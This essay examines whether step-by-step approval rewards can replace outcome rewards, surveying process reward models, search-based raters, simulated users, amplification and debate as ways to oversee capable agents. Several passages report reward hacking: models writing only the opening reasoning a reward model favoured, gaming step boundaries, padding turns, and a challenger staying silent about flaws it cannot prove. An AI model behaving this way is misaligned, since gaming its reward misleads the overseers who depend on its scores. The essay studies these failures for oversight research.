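JEV's scores for other agents' actions had the same flaw. In an episode where the goal was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, JEV gave 0.79 to putting the cold mug away and only 0.20 to opening the microwave later. When given the rest of the episode, it raised the score for opening the microwave to 0.76. An agent that learned only from JEV's forecasts could well have learned to put mugs away cold. The agents in these experiments also had an outcome reward, which they received only if they heated the mug.

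## Do the step rewards used to train reasoning models rely on foresight?

JEV had to guess whether an action would lead to a good outcome. Most step rewards for language models are produced in other ways, though people often cite their successes as support for judging an agent one step at a time. The best-known results come from mathematics, and what we can learn from them about foresight depends on where the scores came from.

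| Source of the score | What the score records | Does anyone predict the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A person marks the step as correct or incorrect | Whether the step is valid | No |
| A model finishes the solution several times from that step | How often the finished solutions are right | No, a program checks the answers |
| The same rollouts, before and after the step | How much the step changes the success rate | No |
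| A person or model judges how promising the step is | The expected result, before anyone knows it | Yes |

### Marking steps as correct

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and grade-school word problems. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another imitated solutions written by people. Their error rates on final answers were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But when the final answer was right, the first had made a reasoning mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. For example, one solution gave the right number of face masks for two days after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

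Uesato and colleagues also paid people to mark steps. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's whole solution, and marked the first step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. These ratings used hindsight, because annotators could check the solutions instead of predicting whether a step would need undoing. The researchers used about 10,000 of the ratings to train a process reward model, a network that scores each step. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model to predict whether the final answer would be right.

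One of their training methods resembles myopic optimisation because it treated each step as its own episode. The language model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the process reward model picked one, and the solution continued from there. The language model then learned to imitate the solutions built this way. In another version, it learned to imitate whole solutions picked by the outcome reward model.

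| Training signal | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, best of 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then correct final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then process reward model | 34.4% | 12.9% |

Scoring steps therefore worked about as well as scoring final answers here, and nothing passed later scores back to earlier steps. Outcomes still had some influence, because Uesato and colleagues started the process reward model from the outcome reward model's weights, as they had too few human labels to train it from scratch.

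The scores also required no foresight. If every step of a solution is valid and the last one states the answer, the answer is right, so a person who checks all the steps has checked the outcome too. In a game, checking that every move is legal doesn't check the outcome. Quiet and the sacrifice are both legal in the tree, so marking them both "correct" wouldn't help an agent choose. Uesato and colleagues expected the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, and gave chip design as a contrast. A developer can reward a layout for its measured power consumption and area, but rating each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

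### Choosing among finished solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. They knew the correct final answers but had no reference solutions.

To test a reward model, the researchers had a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the reward model chose one solution per problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, well ahead of both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. The order was the same on more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, where the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

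Lightman and colleagues did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They deliberately left that for later work, although OpenAI announced in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) that it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Choosing among finished solutions takes no foresight, because the reward model can read each one to the end. It is also a less demanding test of the reward model than training, because a model trained on the scores can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

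A failed early attempt at collecting labels gives more evidence about foresight. People rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had marked as positive, or from a neutral one if there were none. Their ratings therefore steered the solution as it was being written. Many solutions got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that sounded reasonable but made little progress. The labellers could tell whether a step was correct and knew the answer, but they often couldn't lead the model to it. The researchers switched to labelling the model's finished solutions, and the early method supplied only about 5% of the data.

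### Counting right answers

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with rollouts. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, a second model finished the solution eight times from that step, and a program compared the results with the answer key. The "soft" score is the share of answers that were correct, and the "hard" score is 1 if any were correct and 0 otherwise.

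*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argued that a step should be rewarded for how much it changes the success rate of the policy that finishes the solutions. This change is the step's advantage under that policy.

| Point in the solution | Right answers out of 8 | Soft score | Hard score | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 2 | 0.25 | | |
| After a clever substitution | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.5 |
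| After restating the equation | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| After a sign error | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.625 |
| After the wrong final answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

The progress scores add up to −0.25, which is the final result of 0 minus the initial success rate of 0.25. Outcome reward would penalise the substitution along with every other step, but the progress score rewards it and gives nothing for restating the equation. The hard score misses the sign error because one of the eight continuations repaired it. Such misses would be common, since even if only 10% of continuations from a step succeed, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

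Nobody had to understand why the substitution helps, since the answer key supplied all the information. Likewise, in the chess-like tree, a program that chose moves at random after the sacrifice would average 5.5, which is enough to beat the quiet move even if no rater understood the follow-up.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on the hard scores and used it to reward each step when training reasoning models. The network scored these steps without seeing how they turned out. But its foresight came from earlier outcomes, because it had learned to forecast from answers that a program had checked. A developer without an answer key could not have trained it. With these rewards, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. With an outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

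Setlur and colleagues added progress to the outcome reward instead of replacing it. Their models reached a test accuracy more than 7% higher than with outcome reward alone and learned about six times as efficiently. The gain depended on whose success rate they used to measure progress. Using the agent's own rate adds nothing, because ordinary training on outcomes already estimates how much each step changes the agent's chances. Using a very strong solver's rate doesn't help either, because such a solver succeeds after almost any step. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another. A solver that gets four of the agent's tries succeeds 34% and 76% of the time, so the difference between the steps roughly doubles. With 32 tries, it succeeds 97% and nearly 100% of the time, and the difference almost disappears.

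The best solver for training a model with 9 billion parameters had only 2 billion. This small model only supplied attempts, and the answer key determined which of them had succeeded, so the larger model was not learning from a weaker rater's judgment. Jia and colleagues proved that exact advantages could, in theory, serve as the entire reward. But Setlur and colleagues considered outcome reward critical, because learning from another policy's advantages resembles imitation and may improve on that policy only to some extent.

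### Why DeepSeek rewarded final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason without step rewards. The company DeepSeek rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, only for correct final answers and for following a set format. R1-Zero's score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. 

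Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Finally, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the process.

None of these reasons is about foresight. The second is about checking whether a step is correct, and the third applies to any learned reward. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome rewards for reasoning tasks, and it cautioned that its failures don't show that step rewards can't work. Another of its arguments is closer to the approval ceiling. DeepSeek suspected that training a model to copy human reasoning would keep the model from finding better, "non-human-like" ways to reason. A rater who rewards only familiar reasoning could have the same effect.

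R1-Zero's success isn't evidence against step approval either. The model doesn't interact with the outside world while it reasons about a mathematics problem, so by Byrnes's definition all of its reasoning is a single step. The reward from checking the answer is therefore immediate, which MONA allows. Step approval and outcome reward differ only when an agent acts, the world responds, and the agent has to act again.

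### Scores for an agent's turns

Researchers who train agents over many turns still mostly derive step scores from outcomes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several such methods, including one that splits the final reward among steps. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes another, MT-GRPO, which gives early turns their own score, for example for search quality, plus part of the credit for the final result.

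Agents can exploit turn scores that don't depend on the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that a web agent rewarded for each step may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. *TAMTRL* (2026) prevents this kind of exploit by multiplying every turn's score by the final outcome, so a wrong answer gets no reward on any turn. But an agent that always fails then learns nothing, which is the problem step scores were meant to solve. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends continuing to reward progress that a program can verify, even in failed attempts. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses scores that cancel out over redundant tool calls, much as potential-based rewards do, so an agent gains no reward by padding an episode.

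More detailed credit can even be worse than none. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a shopping-service agent that had to look up a customer, an order and a product before it could change the order. A program checked the changes to the database. The researchers collected one set of attempts, divided the credit in different ways, and measured how well the agent did after a single update.

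| How the agent received credit | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, spread evenly over all turns | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, given to the turns that changed the database | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, given to random turns | 0.513 |

Successful attempts needed a chain of five to eight tool calls, but in 98% of attempts all the measurable progress came on one turn, when the agent changed the order. The earlier lookups changed nothing in the database, so they got no credit when the researchers rewarded only visible progress. Foresight would be most useful for these steps, because a rater could see that looking up the order is necessary before anything in the database changes. Zhou and colleagues didn't test such a rater, and their results cover only one update, but the results show that a program that checks outcomes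 may be unable to identify which steps mattered.

### When step scores replace the outcome

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems without any reward for the final answer. The only reward came from the scores of a process reward model, which they had trained on human labels from OpenAI. When they added up the scores in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately. The models learned to write the introductory thinking that the reward model scored highly, without going on to solve the problem.

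The researchers then scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, adding a fourth step that scores 0.9 raises the sum from 1.9 to 2.8 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. With this change, the models did about as well as models trained on final answers and needed only about 30% as many training steps. The best model also received a final-answer reward on 10% of the problems, which further reduced reward hacking.

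This is the best evidence so far that step scores can replace outcome reward for a language model, but the scores again measure correctness, and the labelers knew the answers. The method isn't myopic either, because a bad step lowers the credit of every earlier step. Training each step only on its own score would remove the benefit of adding more steps, but a model might still prefer safe steps that make no progress to a risky attempt at the solution.

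The models also exploited the division into steps, which DeepSeek had called hard to define. Some models trained by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues wrote their whole answer as a single step, or with no steps at all. *ScalePRM* (2025) also reports that models wrote more and more steps when the reward included the average step score, and that the reward model caught only a few of the errors in the long solutions.

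Other attempts to do without outcomes failed more slowly. *PAPO* (2026) rewarded solutions only for the quality of their reasoning, as judged against a rubric. Accuracy rose to 44.0%, but then the answers grew longer and accuracy declined. Late in training, it fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum. Multiplying the rubric score by the correctness of the answer prevented the collapse. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) found a milder version of this problem with an agent whose step scores came from a network trained on 10,000 rollouts. The scores kept rising after the agent's success rate had begun to fall. Scores from several networks trained on different parts of the data all rose too, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

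These failures show how training can exploit a learned score, but they don't isolate foresight. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) comes closer, though it trained an agent to fly a simulated lunar lander rather than training a language model. The agent had to meet an extra requirement about where to land, which the game's usual reward ignored. It learned from comparisons made every 20 steps instead of from a reward. It landed in 92% of episodes when the comparisons came from the true objective, but in 27% when they came from a language model, with large differences between runs. With an earlier version of the descriptions given to the language model, the agent never landed. The language model's comparisons conveyed the extra requirement, which nearly all the successful landings met, but they were much less useful for learning to fly.

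Zhang describes a result for language-model agents that is similar to JEV's. A language model's judgement was useful alongside program checks but was a poor replacement for them. A method that used checks for some rewards and the model's judgement for others clearly outperformed methods that used only one or the other.

The successes in mathematics therefore support step approval less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues, and Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, did replace outcome reward, but they used checks of correctness, from which the agent would have learned nothing about the value of the sacrifice. Math-Shepherd and the progress rewards would have given the sacrifice credit, but only by playing on from it to see the outcome.

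## Can search supply the foresight that raters lack?

In lookahead search, a program that plays a board game simulates sequences of moves before choosing its next move. It can do this because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. An evaluator estimates how good the resulting positions are, and the program uses those estimates to revise the score of the first move in each sequence.

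In the tree, training with a two-step horizon was enough to overcome the cautious rater's low score for the sacrifice. Search can do the same without training. Even if the evaluator gives the position after the sacrifice a 1, searching one move further finds the follow-up and raises the score to 10. In a longer game, the search has to stop at unfinished positions and use the evaluator there. These positions are often easier to judge because some of the first move's consequences are already on the board.

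### A rater that improves with the agent

AlphaGo Zero used search during training as well as in play. It started from random moves and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a cycle built around one neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a value that predicts who will win.

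Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average value found so far by following the move, *P* is the network's probability for the move, and *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it. *N* is the number that have tried any move from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term directs simulations to moves that have a high probability or have hardly been tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search adds this estimate to the average for every move on the path.

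In the tree, the first simulation of the sacrifice returns the pessimistic 1. If the next simulation continues to the follow-up, it returns 10 and the average rises to 5.5, above the 5 for the quiet move. If the search tries the retreat first, the average is 1 after two simulations, 4 after three and 5.5 after four. But the search must return to the sacrifice after a bad first result, which it will rarely do if the network gives that move almost no probability. During training, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the probabilities at the start of each search.

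The program then plays one of the moves that received the most simulations. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the predicted value *v* towards the actual result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second pulls the network's probability for each move, *p*(*a*), towards π(*a*), the probability that the search gave it. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

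If we treat the network's move probabilities as the agent, the search is its rater. The search sets the target for each position before the program plays the move, and nothing later in the game changes that target, so this half of the training is myopic in form. The rater also stays ahead of the agent because it consists of the current agent plus 1,600 simulations, so any improvement in the agent improves the rater too. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues contrast this with an earlier program for Atari games, whose network learned from a search that never improved because it didn't use the network.

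After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, so the agent (the network alone) was still more than 2,000 points behind its rater (the network with search).

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same cycle to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The researchers used 5,000 chips to play the training games and 64 to train the networks, so most of the hardware went into producing the ratings.

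### Where wins and losses enter

This training could reward a move that no person understood, so a rater of this kind could approve something like Move 37. But its foresight came from outcomes. The network learned to estimate the value of positions from the winners of self-play games, 29 million of them in the 40-day run. Whenever a simulation reached the end of a game, the search also used the exact result under the rules. AlphaGo Zero also used outcomes to choose which network generated the training games. A new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

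Without any of these results, the cycle would have no target to improve towards. If a network valued every position at zero, a search that averaged those values would also return zero, and repeating the cycle would change nothing.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did let forecasts replace some outcomes. To save time, the program resigned when its search forecast a clear loss. They could trust these forecasts because they kept checking them against results. In 10% of games, they turned resignation off and played to the end, then used those games to set the resignation threshold so that the program would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

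The search gives hindsight ratings by the definitions used so far, because it scores a move after simulating its consequences. This loses some of the safety of scoring a move before any consequences are visible. The search also needs a simulator that can play games to the end millions of times.

### Chess from ratings alone

A cleaner test of step ratings would have a strong rater score individual moves, then train an agent on those scores without using the games' results. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, each an estimated chance of winning, and would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

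They then trained networks to predict the scores. The agent predicts a score for every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching ahead. This is very close to Christiano's Arthur, except that Stockfish gives the ratings instead of Hugh.

| Player | Rating in the same tournament |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the rater) | 2711 |
| Agent with 270 million parameters | 2299 |
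| Agent with 136 million parameters | 2259 |
| Agent with 9 million parameters | 2025 |

Accurate ratings were thus enough to train a strong player. Against people in fast online games, the largest agent was rated 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings tend to be high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The agent also played Stockfish's choice of move whenever its own top five moves all appeared almost certain to win and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. Without this help, it sometimes switched back and forth between different ways of winning, because the scores didn't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. Browne had the same trouble in the endgame of queen against rook.

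The agent's 412-point shortfall corresponds to a score of about 9% against its rater. The one-step improvement in Theorem C.4 could not help it overtake Stockfish, because the 2711 version of Stockfish already plays the move with the highest score. An agent that predicted every score exactly would play the same moves as that version, apart from ties, and reach the same rating. Ruoss and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to produce a player much better than its rater.

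The agent fell short of this ceiling because it predicted the scores imperfectly. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to produce each score made almost no difference to a small agent, which solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles instead of 84.0%. A better rater does little for an agent that can't learn the ratings it already has. The ceiling also depends on how the rater divides its time among the moves. Stockfish's own rating rose to 2935 when it could divide roughly the same total time freely, instead of giving each move 50 milliseconds.

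The agent learned more from scores than from examples of good play. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on 40 million scores or 40 million best moves chosen by Stockfish, and the network trained to predict scores was rated about 250 points higher than the one trained to copy the moves. Scores show how bad inferior moves are, information that a record of the best move leaves out.

But the agent had learned to rate only familiar kinds of positions. In a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, the smallest agent's online rating fell from 2054 to 1539. Stockfish can search an unfamiliar position, but the agent has to rely on what it learned from other positions.

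Stockfish also scores moves on the assumption that Stockfish-quality play will follow. A weaker player, like Ross and Bagnell's driver on the narrow road, may be unable to carry out the plan that made a move good. Miłosz and colleagues make a similar point about networks that imitate a search and then play without one. They started with a network from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) and trained it further on its own games, with wins, draws and losses as the reward. After 2,000 updates, the best version had gained about 17 points. They warn that this gain partly reflects luck, because they picked the best of many runs. In this short test, learning from outcomes added little to what the network had learned from search.

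The Chessformer network scored 2466 without search, on the same scale as the 2299 agent. Its design suits chess better, but its training also included game results, so its score doesn't show how much stronger an agent trained on ratings alone could become.

### Leaving the board

Most tasks have no rulebook that gives the result of each action. For example, an agent that emails a customer can't look up how the customer will reply. To search ahead, it needs a world model, a learned model that predicts an action's results.

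Errors in such a model accumulate as the search goes deeper. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, it gets all of a 20-step future right about 36% of the time and all of a 50-step future right about 8% of the time. Many errors will be harmless, but after a serious one, the search is scoring situations that would never arise. Search in Go doesn't have this problem, because a simulated position 50 moves ahead is exactly the position those moves would produce.

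The agent also has far more actions to consider than a chess program does. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so 1,600 simulations can cover all of them and follow the promising ones. Even a short email has far more possible versions than any search could try, and the customer can answer each in many ways. The search can therefore only choose among the few candidates that the agent proposes. If the agent never proposes the sacrifice, the search won't reveal its value.

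The evaluator also tends to overrate the option it scores highest, and a wider search makes this worse. Random errors made the best-looking of 1,000 actions seem about 0.32 better than it was, and the same errors would make the best-looking of a million plans seem almost 0.5 better.

The searchless chess agent always picks the move with the highest predicted score. In one game, it strongly favoured capturing with a rook and rated its position as better. Stockfish's evaluation differed, and the chess masters who analysed the game agreed with Stockfish. One move later, the agent's own evaluation had reversed. A short search would have exposed this mistake, but it would miss a mistake whose consequences appear only after the search stops.

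AlphaGo Zero reduces the problem by averaging many evaluations, so that one overrated position has little influence. It also rotates or reflects each position at random before the network evaluates it, which averages out errors that depend on the board's orientation. Most importantly, if the evaluator overrates a position, the program will tend to play into it and lose, and training will then lower the position's value. An evaluator that never learns from results has no such correction. Even with this correction, KataGo kept misjudging surrounded rings of stones, presumably because such positions seldom came up in self-play.

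How much search adds therefore depends heavily on the networks that guide it. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), 100,000 searches per move raised a network's rating from 1,658 to 3,251, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), 100 simulations per move raised one small chess network from 1,075 to 1,186 and another from 1,467 to 1,469. The second network had a counterpart that judged positions, which played at only 1,078 when it chose the moves itself. If the search relied on similar judgements, their weakness would explain the small gain.

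David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton acknowledge in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world. They propose, without reporting an experiment, that agents plan with world models. A health assistant, for example, could predict how recommending a gym would affect someone's sleep and heart rate. The agent would keep correcting its model against real results, so outcomes would train the model even if they never served directly as the agent's reward.

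### Simulated users

Conversation is one open-ended task where developers have already tried this. A language model can play the user, so a developer can simulate how a conversation might continue after each possible response. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used such simulations to score an assistant's responses one at a time. A rater who judges only the immediate response would tend to undervalue a clarifying question, which adds nothing to an essay at first but may save several rounds of correction.

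For each response, they simulated several continuations of the conversation, usually only a few turns long to save computing power. They scored each continuation for task success and for how engaging another language model rated it, then subtracted a penalty for length. The response's reward was the average of these scores. This worked better than scoring only the immediate response, and simulating more turns generally helped.

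The table compares an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these rewards with the same model simply instructed to ask questions. A language model played the user in these tests too.

| Task | Instructed to ask questions | Trained on simulated futures |
|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to the target article | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, share of programs that passed | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, share of correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |

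These gains are modest and could partly reflect the habits of the simulated user, so Wu, Galley and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. Simulated foresight thus helped real users, but it still relied on a measure of success. The researchers scored the simulated conversations against reference solutions, such as the original article or the correct answer to a problem.

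A later experiment found that the benefit depends on how closely the simulated user resembles real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulators. One was a language model told to act like a user, and another was the same model after further training on what real people had written to chatbots. Language models scored each complete simulated conversation but not its individual steps, so the reward came from simulated outcomes.

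The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards in simulation, but in a study, 283 participants preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-player's unrealistic behaviour, since such models tend to be cooperative and predictable, while people rephrase things confusingly and lose patience. Wu, Galley and colleagues had also used a role-playing simulator and did find a benefit for people. Their participants were all writing documents, and they computed rewards by checking the result against a reference.

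Replacing a 14-billion-parameter role-player with a 32-billion-parameter one brought no significant gain on a benchmark built from real conversations. But when the simulators were trained on human messages, the same increase in size raised the assistant's win rate over its untrained version from 68.4% to 75.0%. A larger model could make better use of evidence about real users, but its general ability didn't make up for a lack of that evidence.

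Each human message after the first was a real person's reaction to something a chatbot had written, so the evidence consisted of recorded consequences. The chatbots were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024. A simulator trained on these records should be most reliable for responses like the ones those chatbots gave. If an assistant tried an approach that none of them had used, the simulator's predictions of how people would react would be guesses, and a human rater would need its help most in those cases.

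## Can AI assistance, debate or decomposition make raters good enough?

The approval ceiling limits an agent only if the agent could otherwise surpass its rater. Rohin Shah, one of the MONA researchers, has argued that the agent never needs to, because the rater can be a person working with AI helpers, and together they can be more capable than the agent, though much slower. The agent learns to do quickly what the rater could have worked out given enough time. It may become far better than any unaided person and still be worse than its rater. It can even propose things the rater never thought of, as long as the rater would eventually have thought of them.

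A Go professional with KataGo on a laptop is a rater of this kind. The pair would probably have approved Move 37, and an agent trained on their ratings could beat every professional who plays alone. But KataGo learned Go from the results of games, and most long tasks have no comparable program. Shah's argument therefore depends on whether developers can build a strong rater in some other way and keep it more capable than the agent as the agent improves. He accepts this condition, and doesn't expect myopic training to generalise much better than ordinary reinforcement learning if the agent has to become more capable than its rater.

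The rater can be slow because it doesn't have to score every action. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano has the agent act without review 99% of the time. If a review takes ten times the resources of an action, reviewing the other 1% adds only 10% to the total. For this to work, the agent must be able to learn from few ratings.

### Building the rater out of the agent

Christiano's best-known method for strengthening a rater is iterated amplification. A person who faces a hard question splits it into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The person and the copies together are the rater. A new model then learns to produce, in a single pass, the kind of answer that took them an hour. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new model, so the rater is stronger, and the process repeats. If the person asks ten questions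 each time, after five rounds one answer from the model replaces a tree of 100,000 small questions.

In the chess-like tree, the cautious rater would split "What is the sacrifice worth?" into "What happens after the follow-up?" and "What happens after the retreat?" Helpers answer 10 and 1, and the rater takes the higher number. The rater has to think to ask about both moves, but doesn't have to become a bolder player.

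AlphaGo Zero's training used a similar cycle, but its search could reach the end of a game, where the rules determined the true result. In amplification, only the person's judgement and the helpers' knowledge keep the answers from drifting. If each small answer is right 99% of the time, a conclusion that requires ten of them is right about 90% of the time. One level higher, a conclusion that requires 100 small answers is right only about 37% of the time. The person can catch random slips by asking the same question in several ways, but not a mistake that all the helpers share.

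### Splitting a judgement into parts

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation, argue for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They point out that many important tasks, such as making a 30-year forecast, have no outcome to train on, or none for decades. If developers can only train on outcomes, they will get systems that are good at tasks with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention, and poor at long-term planning. Breaking long tasks into short ones that people can grade would avoid this.

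Their main example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer defines the question, searches for studies, checks whether each one is a randomised trial on similar people, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. A person can grade each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work. Stuhlmüller and Byun make a similar point about the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and how it would unfold. But both methods depend on earlier outcomes. Engineers test parts, and medical researchers prefer randomised trials partly because other kinds of study have misled them.

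A rater has to forecast as well as check to give step approval. Suppose an agent has 40 hours of computing time to improve a language model and proposes to use 8 of them removing duplicate documents from the training data and retraining. The rater could break the question of this step's value into smaller questions, as follows (the answers are invented).

| Sub-question | How a helper could answer it | Answer |
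|---|---|---|
| How much of the data is duplicated? | Inspect a sample | 30% |
| How likely is it that removing the duplicates will help? | Look for similar cases in published work | 60% |
| If it helps, how much will the score rise? | Use the same published cases | 5 points |
| How much would the next-best use of 8 hours gain? | Ask the same questions about that | 2 points |

The expected gain is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, which is more than the alternative's 2, so the rater approves the step. The first answer is an observation that anyone can repeat. The decision depends mostly on the second answer, the 60% chance of success, because the step is worse than the alternative if that chance is below 40%. The rater can split that question again, such as by asking how closely the published cases resemble this one. Eventually, though, a helper will give a number because similar things have tended to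 work. That is often a good reason, and a rater who refused to use it would forecast much less accurately, but the rater can't check it any further.

The calculation also leaves out what the agent would learn from the experiment. A failure might show that the real problem lies elsewhere, which could be worth more than 5 points or nothing, depending on what the agent thinks of next. The rater can't calculate that value by adding up the parts, and the same is true of a Go move that helps a little in several parts of the board at once. Some skills don't involve explicit reasons. Christiano gives the example of a drone, which is much easier to train on how well it flies than on its explanations of individual motor commands.

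Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that researchers in computer vision and language processing first built systems from separate parts, then replaced them with systems trained end to end, which worked much better.

### Paying a model to object

A person can easily overlook a flaw that a second model would find. In Christiano's design, the agent proposes an action, and in the 1% of cases set aside for review, a second model decides whether to challenge it. If the second model doesn't challenge the proposal, it receives no reward and the action goes ahead. If it does, the person examines the proposal with the help of further assistants, then gives each model a reward of +1 or −1, depending on whether the proposal was good and whether the challenge was appropriate. The agent doesn't carry out the challenged action, so the person never sees its consequences.

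Let *q* be the probability that the person will side with the challenger. The expected reward for challenging is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is positive only when *q* is above one half. The challenger therefore learns to raise objections that the person will accept. If it finds a real flaw but can't convince the person, it gets more reward by staying quiet. Its silence is therefore evidence only that it found no flaw it was likely to be able to demonstrate, and the proposal may still be flawed.

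Christiano listed several conditions that must hold for AI assistance to work. Models must be able to explain their actions nearly as well as they choose them, and the person they assist must be able to judge those explanations. The helpers must also learn to help without any outside measure of success, because if one existed, the developer could let the agent act and score the result. Finally, the agent must not find useless actions that withstand criticism.

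In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models take turns arguing, and the one a judge finds more convincing gets the reward. One might defend the sacrifice and the other the quiet move. If the second claims that the sacrifice loses because the agent will have to retreat, the first can point to the follow-up.

Their main theorem explains why debate might help a weak judge. A game with 30 options at each of 50 moves has 30⁵⁰ lines of play, far too many to check. But a judge who wants to know which side is winning can ask each debater to play one side. If both play perfectly, the judge has to read only one line of 50 moves and apply the rules at the end. More generally, a judge who can check only short arguments can use debate between perfect players to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable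 amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single adviser, the same judge could settle only questions whose right answer has a short proof.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who always decides the last point correctly. The rules settle that point in a board game, but a debate about whether to send an email comes down to how the customer will react, which no rule can settle. Real debaters are also imperfect. A dishonest one can build an argument from hundreds of claims, making it hard for the honest one to find the false claim even if both know that the conclusion is wrong. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only about as much computation as its opponent. It works as long as small changes in the probabilities of individual claims don't change the conclusion much.

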